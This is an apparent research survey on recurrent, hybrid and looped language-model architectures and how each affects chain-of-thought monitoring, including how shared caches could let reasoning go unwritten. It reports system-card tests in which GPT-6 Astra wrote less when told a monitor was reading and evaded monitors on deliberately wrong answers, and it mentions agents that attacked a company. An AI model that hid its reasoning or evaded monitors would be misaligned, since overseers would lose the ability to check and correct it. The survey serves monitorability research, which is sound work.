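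A delta-rule layer can't do that kind of work over the length of a text, because k, v and b all come from the layer below. For the next update to depend on the tracked state, the layer has to pass what it reads from the state to a higher layer, which then makes its own update. K3 has 93 layers, so this can happen fewer than a hundred times, however long the text is. In this respect, K3 is like an ordinary transformer with a good counter in most of its layers. Grazzi and colleagues mention earlier work that changed DeltaNet so that updates could depend on the state itself. This made the recurrence nonlinear, which removed the limit but also made it hard to run in parallel.

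Silent tracking can still matter for oversight. A model that can keep exact track of which variable holds which value, or how many times someone has checked its work, doesn't need to write those things down, so a monitor loses the chance to read them. Such notes might show what the model is paying attention to, even though they contain little of its reasoning.

### Kimi K3 in production

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention, which covers the whole text. The full-attention layers are every fourth layer and the last one, according to SemiAnalysis, which took the positions from the model's configuration file.

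The attention layers are mainly for recall, and the recurrent layers save a great deal of memory. According to figures from Merrill, Li and colleagues, standard attention stores 512 mebibytes per layer for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 mebibyte. If only the amount of unwritten information mattered, replacing attention with recurrence would therefore give an overseer less to worry about.

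K3 also has Attention Residuals, which vary how much a layer draws on the output of each earlier layer. These connections operate within a single token. They don't carry information from a high layer to a low layer at the next token, so they don't create the kind of loop that would let hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next.

Redwood Research describes K3 as the one recent exception to the slow growth of depth in open models. It considers K3 "somewhat concerning from a monitorability perspective" compared with normal transformers because K3 has greater NLS depth. But it thinks K3 is probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by adding layers.

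That ranking makes sense because an additional ordinary layer has its own learned parameters and a nonlinear feed-forward part, which give the model another chance to act on an intermediate result. K3's extra steps come from multiplying matrices together in a fixed pattern, which the model can't change partway through. These steps do carry information about the text, so they contribute more than the normalization routine that inflates DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score. But if K3 keeps b below 1, they don't provide exact tracking either. Redwood Research also notes that such overestimates are small compared with the increase from a design that feeds unreadable vectors back into the model at every token.

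K3 seems to depend heavily on its written reasoning. Moonshot warns that its output quality may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software doesn't pass back all of its earlier thinking. That would be surprising if the recurrent state carried the important parts of that thinking. However, Moonshot trained K3 with its full thinking history included, so the instability may only reflect an unfamiliar input format.

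Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. K3's unusual depth comes from its KDA layers. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 of them and replaces full attention in the other 24 layers with a sparse version that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one.

### Hybrids become common

In October 2025, *Kimi Linear* by Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented a hybrid of KDA and attention layers as a drop-in replacement for models that use only full attention. A year later, many of the leading open models had delta-rule layers. Siems and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen models and Olmo Hybrid as using Gated DeltaNet, and recent models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI as using KDA. Raschka identifies the Z.ai model as GLM-5.3-Flash. Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba-2 layers instead of delta-rule layers. When Merrill, Li and colleagues surveyed the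 field in spring 2026, the largest hybrids had 9 billion active parameters, and K3 has more than eleven times as many.

Not every leading developer has made the switch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no DeltaNet layers, and the architectures of most closed models are secret.

Olmo Hybrid gives the cleanest evidence of why developers like the design. Merrill, Li and colleagues built it to match Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size, and trained it on similar data. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of finding and using information in 64,000-token texts, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Gains like these give companies a commercial reason to adopt recurrent layers, unrelated to hidden reasoning.

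Attention and recurrence also do more together than either does alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves this for a task that bears directly on how much a model must write. The model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must report the bit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. Steifer compares this to asking an agent to list all events that happened while a user was logged in, which requires both a running record and a lookup.

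- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer at once, with no written working.
- A model with only attention layers must first write a text whose length grows as some power of the input's length.
- A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state that grows with the input. If its state is too small, no amount of writing helps, because it has already lost the bit before it learns which one to report.

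The proof assumes fixed-precision numbers, and Steifer says the exact result depends on how one models rounding. It also limits b to at most 1, as in the Qwen models, but has to present each bit as two tokens for the odd-or-even count to work. With those caveats, a change of architecture in this case removes a chain of thought that was strictly necessary before. That chain of thought was a running count, and a monitor would have learned very little about intentions from it.

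Interpretability researchers have begun to study how attention and recurrent layers divide the work in real models. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attention helps when the next token repeats something from the text, and recurrence helps when it depends on a series of ordered updates, such as the current value of a variable in a program. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids that already retrieve information successfully, and argues that the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers then use to search. If this holds widely, a hybrid's unwritten state helps determine which parts of the text it looks up, and tools that inspect only the attention layers would not show where that choice came from.

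None of this work measures how much a hybrid can do without a chain of thought compared with a matching transformer, or whether its chain of thought is harder to monitor. Olmo Hybrid's benchmark gains don't answer the question, since better knowledge or recall could produce them without any increase in hidden reasoning. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be good subjects for a direct test because they differ in little besides the recurrent layers. Olmo Hybrid also uses the wider range of b, so an advantage in silent tracking should be easier to detect there than in K3. A test would need to separate problems in which the text supplies a long series of updates from problems in which each step depends on the last result. The theory predicts that the hybrid will gain on the first kind and hardly at all on the second.

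## A Sokoban-playing network: planning inside a nonlinear recurrent state

The clearest evidence that a recurrent state can develop a plan, and not just store one, comes from a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its recurrence is nonlinear, and the parts of its state affect one another at every update, so its updates generally can't be merged the way a thousand Mamba or delta-rule updates can be merged in ten rounds. Researchers have found the network's plans in its state, watched them develop before the first move, and changed them by editing the state. This kind of recurrence is slow to train, so most large language models don't use it.

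### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks by trial and error on generated levels with four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area. The networks received rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. The researchers didn't give them the rules of the game or a search procedure.

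Their best design is the DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network in which gates control how much of the state to keep and how much to replace. Unlike Mamba's multipliers, these gates depend on the network's own previous output as well as the input, which makes the recurrence nonlinear. "Conv" means the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board and updates each list using those of neighbouring squares.

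Most studies use a version with three layers, which run three times for every move. If iₜ is the encoded picture of the board and f is one run through the layers, the state s changes as follows:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Each run is a "tick". The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, which an ordinary transformer can do only by writing a token. One move therefore takes nine sequential layer-steps, and a game of the maximum 120 moves takes 1,080. The state carries over from move to move.

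After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set. A deep network without recurrence solved 96%, and an LSTM without the grid layout solved 74%, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the result. Many easy levels don't require memory between moves. Guez and colleagues trained a smaller DRC whose state they erased before every move, and it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. They built a medium set from levels that this smaller network failed to solve in ten attempts.

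### Extra time before the first move

Researchers can test whether the network uses its state to work out a solution by holding the player still at the start of a level and showing the network the same picture repeatedly. The network gets no new information, so any improvement must come from further computation on the state. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten of these "thinking steps" let the DRC solve about 5% more of the medium levels. The LSTM without the grid layout didn't improve.

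In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Six thinking steps add 54 sequential layer-steps to the computation, whereas filler tokens in a transformer add no depth.

The extra time mostly prevented hasty moves. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have those thinking steps.

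The network had also learned to gain computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. An observer could have guessed from the cycles that the network was computing something, but could not have told what it was computing.

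### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property out of a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe took the 32 numbers that a layer stored there and predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. A second probe predicted the player's own steps. With only 160 weights each, the probes were too simple to solve puzzles themselves, and they did far better than similar probes that were given only the board.

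Combined across the board's squares, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then gave the network five thinking steps (15 ticks) in each of 1,000 games. During those steps, the paths increasingly matched the moves the network later made, although the board did not change. In the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

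A probe may pick up a by-product of the plan instead of the plan itself, so Bush and colleagues also edited the state. They designed levels with a short route and a long route and, by mirroring and rotating them, made 200 for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. They then used the probes' own weights to mark the short route as "never" and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes (percentage of successes):

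| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits often worked too, and their success varied widely between random probes, so disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random edits there almost always failed.

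Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, editing the state on ordinary difficult levels. Their edits sent a box in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time, and in at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5% of the time. The probe for the player's steps predicted fairly well, but edits based on it succeeded only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same two measures. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a probe has found what drives a network's behaviour.

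### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the plan to particular weights. The DRC has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. The paper identified 59 of these channels as path channels. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

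Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an open row and its target is square 7. In simplified form, the network plans the six pushes like this:

- Weights that respond to the picture mark "right" at square 1, next to the box, and at square 6, next to the target.
- Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy each mark one square further, forward from the box and backward from the target. This marks squares 2 and 5.
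- The same weights then mark squares 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.

Each extension depends on the one before. A path of six pushes takes two rounds of extension, and a path of 60 would take 29.

Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can form. Other kernels pass marks from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path can turn. If two routes lead away from the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second move until the first is over.

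To check that these channels carry the plan over time, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. This lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the path channels directly changed the player's steps more reliably than the earlier probes had (53.2% compared with 20.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

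Researchers disagree about whether this is search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles searching from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scored rival plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it did no explicit search. The 2025 study describes competing paths whose strength works somewhat like a score. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how strictly one defines a goal. The path channels don't represent the penalty for each step, and short routes tend to win only because their two halves meet sooner. Still, the interventions show that the network builds a route over many dependent steps and acts on it.

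The plans also had a maximum length. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the 2024 network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upward, no matter how many thinking steps it was given. The design allows any number of ticks, so the limit probably came from the learned weights. In the 2025 study, multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 stabilized longer paths and let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. Testing only the original network would therefore have underestimated what it could do after a small change to its weights.

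### What carries over to language models

These studies show that people can sometimes read a nonlinear recurrent state with simple tools, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The state has the same layout as the board, there are only four moves, and the researchers knew in advance what a plan would look like. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels remained unlabelled. A language model's state has no such layout, and its plans could be about anything. Kimi K3 also has about two million times as many parameters as the DRC.

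The studies also don't show that a language model with a nonlinear state would learn to plan in that state for long stretches. Sokoban rewards planning in every game, but most words in ordinary text don't require it. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. They also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so planning itself doesn't require a recurrent state. Recurrence lets the network continue a plan from one move to the next.

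### The cost of training one token at a time

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer layer can process all the tokens at once. A nonlinear recurrent layer generally has to process them one at a time, because it needs the state at each token to compute the state at the next. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 100,000 sequential updates. Stacking 60 such layers raises the total only to 100,059 steps, since each layer can start as soon as the one below has finished the first token. But each step processes at most one token per layer, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. Training on many texts at once uses more of the chip but doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps for each text.

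This drawback barely affects the Sokoban network, whose games last at most 120 moves. It also matters much less after training, because transformers generate text one token at a time too.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, presents a way to train nonlinear recurrences in parallel. It uses Newton's method, which solves a hard equation by repeatedly solving an easier linear one. The program guesses the states at all tokens at once, then replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess. This gives a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve, as in Mamba. The solution becomes the next guess.

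As an example, take the update "square the state, divide by 4 and add 1", starting from 0:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one iteration | 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.4375 |
| After two iterations | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4834 |
| True states | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4835 |

Two iterations come within 0.0001 of the true states. In the worst case, the method needs as many iterations as there are tokens, which would make it slower than running the updates in order. For the networks that Danieli and colleagues trained, three iterations were always enough. The number of sequential rounds in one layer, for 100,000 tokens, is then roughly:

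| Method | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrence, one token after another | 100,000 |
| Nonlinear recurrence with three Newton iterations | 3 × 17 = 51 |
| Linear recurrence with a parallel scan | 17 |

The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple sequential program. Danieli and colleagues used it to train versions of two classic nonlinear designs, the LSTM and the GRU, with about 7 billion parameters each. The LSTM version had a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU version 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). All four models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so the comparison provides little evidence about reasoning. On the odd-or-even task, single-layer versions of both nonlinear designs scored 100%, while Mamba-2 and the transformer scored about 50%.

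To get this speed, Danieli and colleagues removed nearly all mixing between the parts of the state from the recurrence. As with Mamba, merging updates that mix the parts of a large state takes too much computation. In the GRU version, each number in the state evolves separately, and in the LSTM version the numbers evolve in separate pairs. The Sokoban network's planning depends on mixing, since marks pass from square to square and from one direction's channel to another. A ParaRNN layer couldn't run that algorithm within its recurrence and would have to pass the intermediate results up to higher layers.

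Fast convergence also limits how much hidden reasoning these recurrences can do. If three iterations reproduce the states, a circuit of about 51 rounds can do what looked like 100,000 dependent steps. The opaque serial depth of these models is therefore probably much closer to Mamba's than to that of a recurrence that needs every step. A recurrence that did need every step would take far more iterations, so ParaRNN would lose its training-speed advantage on the kind of long serial computation that worries overseers.

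### The case for building recurrent models anyway

Some researchers think language models need recurrence to improve. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the rule that information in a transformer can only move upward through the layers, so a model that keeps updating its picture of a situation eventually runs out of layers.

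Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then said he would very likely find a cash machine there. They cite an analysis of a similar error in the smaller Gemma 2. The model settled on the river bank only in its deeper layers, so the shallow layers at later tokens still worked with the ambiguous word. A recurrent model could feed the settled meaning back to the shallow layers. A chain of thought could do so too, but Mozer and colleagues call that "a cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. It also uses computation and space in the text.

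The architectural argument is sound, but these examples are weak evidence for it. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make the bank mistake much less often. In another example, Gemini 3 Thinking had to pick a secret number for the user to guess. It wrote 42 in its chain of thought, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was in the text, so the model didn't fail for lack of a place to store it. Mozer and colleagues also concede that transformers can often look up the information they need instead of tracking it, and can shorten some series of updates by merging them.

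Another 2026 paper from Google DeepMind draws the opposite conclusion from the same upward-only rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning in its chain of thought. Mozer and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly want to move inferences out of the text and into internal activity. An overseer would miss little if the model only remembered internally which bank someone meant. But a channel that can pass any state from deep layers back to shallow ones could also carry a plan and let the model keep working on it.

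Developers could get part of the benefit without that channel. Mozer and colleagues recommend, among other directions, the delta-rule model with the wider range of b, which can track many kinds of change and still train in parallel. They maintain that arbitrary updates require some sequential training, and they look for ways to reduce it. One way is to update the state once per sentence instead of once per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens with 20-token sentences would need 5,000 sequential updates. They also cite a 2026 method by Oncescu and colleagues that makes training a recurrent transformer scale almost linearly with the length of the text, where a simple implementation scales quadratically. A developer could also pre-train an ordinary transformer in parallel and add recurrence only in a later stage, so that only a small part of the training would be slow.

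## GPT-6 Astra: looped layers and the question of a shared cache

The Sokoban network looped through its layers at every move and carried its state over to the next move. A looped transformer also loops through some of its layers, but it starts afresh at each token. Press reports describe GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. Looping gives a model more unwritten steps per token, but the number of these steps normally doesn't grow with the length of the text. It can grow if early loops read cache entries that later loops wrote for earlier tokens. In its statements around Astra's launch, OpenAI didn't say whether the model does this.

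### How Huginn reuses four layers

The clearest example of looping is Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers, in three groups:

- Two opening layers convert the tokens into vectors, e.
- A block of four layers, R, runs again and again. It starts from random noise, s₀, and each loop computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
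- Two closing layers convert the last result into probabilities for the next token.

With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. That makes 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64.

The block receives e in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses the data at each step to improve a guess. The random start trains the block to reach the same endpoint from any starting point, so that extra loops refine an answer instead of making it worse.

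The number of loops varied randomly between training steps, with an average of 32. It was usually somewhat lower than that and occasionally much higher. By the paper's formula, roughly one step in twenty used more than 64 loops. To save memory, backpropagation covered only the last eight loops. Because the model was trained with many different loop counts, users could choose the number when they ran it.

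More loops raised Huginn's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. The model wrote out its working in this test, so the loops supplemented the chain of thought rather than replacing it. A version with weights averaged from several points in training reached 47% with 64 loops, though the averaging may account for part of that gain. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored about 2% and the looped model about 10%. The looped model did far more computation per token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of depth from the benefit of extra computation.

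The number of useful loops depended on the task. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, and after about 32 loops when it contained 25 to 50 examples. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, and it predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. The loop count therefore limits the depth a model can use, but the depth it does use may be much lower.

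### Each loop as another set of layers

Raschka explains how looping affects the KV cache through the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. The first layer runs twice per token, as step 1 and step 23. It uses the same weights both times, but it receives different vectors and so produces different keys and values. The program stores the two sets separately, and at the next token each step reads its own set.

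Information flows here as it would in an ordinary transformer with 44 layers. A result from the second loop can affect the second loop at later tokens, but it can't get back into the first loop unless the model writes it down. Looping by itself carries no new state from one token to the next. If a model runs a four-layer block ten times, the longest path through the block without writing anything down is 40 layer-steps, however long the text is.

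Looping reduces the weights the program has to store, from 44 layers' worth to 22, but it saves little computation, because two passes through 22 layers take about as much as one pass through 44. It doesn't shrink the cache either. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard cache keeps keys and values for every layer in every loop, so its size grows in proportion to the loop count. With 32 loops, Huginn's four-layer block stores 128 sets of keys and values per token instead of four. Developers therefore have a practical reason, unrelated to hidden reasoning, to let loops share cache entries.

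### When an early loop reads a later loop's results

Huginn can run with a limited number of cache slots, which the loops use in rotation. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and loop 18 overwrites what loop 2 stored. This works without retraining because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop, so entries from different loops have the same format. On a conversation test, Huginn scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 with a full cache.

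In September 2026, a researcher pointed out what this does to hidden depth. Take a model with ten loops and five slots:

- At token 1, loop 1 stores its results in slot 1. Loop 6 later overwrites them.
- At token 2, loop 1 reads slot 1 and finds what loop 6 stored at token 1. Loops 2 to 5 build on this, and loop 6 stores the outcome in slot 1.
- At token 3, loop 1 reads that outcome, and the process continues.

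Each new token moves the calculation back five loops, which makes room for five more. Over T tokens, the longest chain of computation that is never written out as text is 5 × (T − 1) + 10 loops. For a thousand tokens, this is 5,005 loops, or 20,020 layer-steps in a four-layer block, compared with 40 layer-steps when every loop has its own slot. The model still has to produce tokens to make room for the reasoning, but those tokens could be about anything. Geiping and colleagues say that reading later loops' results in this way makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

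Fewer slots make the effect larger. If Huginn ran 32 loops with four slots, loop 1 would read the results of loop 29 from the previous token. Each token would then add at most 28 loops, or 112 layer-steps.

Two other features of Huginn might provide a similar route. The model can stop looping early at a token when another loop barely changes its prediction. Later tokens may then need cache entries that don't exist, in which case the model uses the deepest available entry. If it does this only when an entry is missing, results still move from earlier loops to later ones, for example from loop 5 at one token to loop 8 at the next. If it does this in every loop, which the paper's wording also allows, then loop 1 can read the cache entry from the previous token's final loop.

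The other feature is a warm start, in which the looping at a new token begins from the previous token's final state instead of noise. This saved one or two loops per token. It also passes information directly from the last loop at one token to the first loop at the next, but it is probably a poor way to carry a plan, because training pushes the block towards an endpoint that doesn't depend on the starting state. Cache entries, by contrast, influence every loop through attention, so they help to determine the endpoint.

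The downward route through the cache requires processing tokens in sequence, because loop 1 at one token can read the results of loop 6 at the previous token only after all six loops have run there. This already happens when a model generates text. But a transformer normally processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, and does the same in most of its training. Loop 1 then runs at every token before loop 6 runs at any, so slot 1 still contains loop 1's results when loop 1 reads it. The route therefore works only during text generation, and the model gets little training in how to use it. A developer who wanted it to work throughout would have to process tokens one after another and accept slow training, as with nonlinear recurrences.

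Sharing a cache can also hurt performance. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared cache for their model's two loops, which halved the cache's size, but the model did worse and they released the version with separate caches.

### What is known about Astra's design

The public discussion began about two days before Astra's release on September 3, 2026, with The Information's article *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) says the article revealed that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that the article likened the method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

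Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra loops its layers. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile for reasons that didn't depend on architecture, and promised to share more about Astra's design later.

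The looping was still unconfirmed when Raschka reviewed the evidence about a week after the launch. He considers it highly likely but points out that Pachocki's sentence would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI kept revising its safety report on Astra until at least September 29, but none of the changes it logged concern the architecture. The claim that Astra loops its layers therefore rests on press reporting. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* puts the number of loops at three or four, but this is a guess.

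Pachocki's figure is imprecise because it is relative to GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI hasn't published. It also covers several models, and two models within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth could differ from each other by a factor of four. For example, Astra could be twice as deep as GPT-4 and another model half as deep.

He also didn't define the depth of a computation graph. If he meant opaque serial depth as Redwood Research uses the term, which can build up across many tokens, his statement rules out a shared cache that adds depth with every token. His statement doesn't rule out such a cache if he meant the depth of the computation for one token.

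### Reactions to the report

Before Pachocki's reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

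Looping happens between one token and the next, and a looped model can still write a chain of thought like any other. OpenAI's measurements show that Astra does. Part of the alarm came from misunderstanding this, as when Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka suggests a milder worry, that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but he adds that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

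*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters and looping as such does not, so a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. This is correct if every loop keeps its own cache entries, because information then flows through the two models in the same way. It fails if the loops share entries, because the first loop can then read what the second loop stored, while a 64-layer transformer with an ordinary cache has no route from layer 33 back to layer 1.

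Critics who accepted Pachocki's figure still worried that the depth could increase. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the figure was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. He asked whether the model could run at much greater depth with little or no further training, whether its ability to reason without writing had jumped above the trend, and whether the new design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

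Whether changing the loop count would help depends on how the model was trained. Huginn worked with 64 loops because its training used widely varying numbers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on small models in which performance became unpredictable beyond the loop count used in training. It also lists the loop counts of larger models, which have fallen from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters. An AI model compiled that survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. But Nanbeige's developers independently settled on two loops, because a third brought little benefit and made training slower and less stable. For now, large loop counts don't seem worthwhile, at least in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

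Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a limit on depth is reassuring unless it is very low. Circuit complexity specialists he consulted told him that bounding a circuit's depth achieves little until the bound is tight. He considers a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". He seems to be measuring depth in layers, and leading models already have dozens.

### OpenAI's measurements of Astra

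Whatever its architecture, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol and includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI):

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
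| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without a chain of thought (AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the chain of thought caught, when the model had orders to avoid detection | below 11% | nearly 100% |

The third row is the most relevant to hidden reasoning. An 8.6-fold increase is about three doublings, which would take over two years at the pace Redwood Research found in earlier models, one doubling every nine months. This suggests the answer to Greenblatt's second question is yes. AISI warns, however, that the estimate may be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, and Redwood Research used its own set of problems.

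In tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Much of the gap came from shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test settings and remained in two. Astra's actions, however, were more revealing than Sol's.

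In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When monitoring wasn't mentioned, Astra's chain of thought revealed the attack every time. When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks involved no chain of thought at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly while it worked on code. The problems normally take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its text and its actions always noticed it working on them. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs for a problem inside unrelated text.

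That result is some evidence that Astra has no shared cache, or at least that it hasn't learned to exploit one. With a shared cache, Astra could have written about code and used those tokens to do the mathematics without writing it down.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error on problems. OpenAI's statement about architecture doesn't cover the jump in what Astra can do without a chain of thought, although OpenAI reports that this ability is correlated with the control.

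### LatentMathBench

The researcher who had raised the issue of cache sharing then built a test for it. LatentMathBench generates long calculations in which every line changes one of a few variables. One example begins with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3:

| Line | New value |
|---|---|
| b = b − d | 6 |
| d = a + 1 | 9 |
| b = b − c | 4 |
| c = d − b | 5 |

The prompt continues for another sixteen lines and ends with a question about the final value of d, which is 9. Each line is followed by a short remark such as "b is now ...", with the value left out. These remarks give the model extra tokens for working out each value as it reads. A model with a shared cache could in theory do one step per line throughout the prompt.

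The model had to reply with a single number. The system prompt told it not to reason first, and the researcher checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. Astra never used any. Most of OpenAI's other models have a setting that turns reasoning off. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's models because the company's filters blocked the requests.

The score is the number of steps at which a model still gets half the answers right. Astra's was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The researcher found this surprising given Pachocki's claim about depth.

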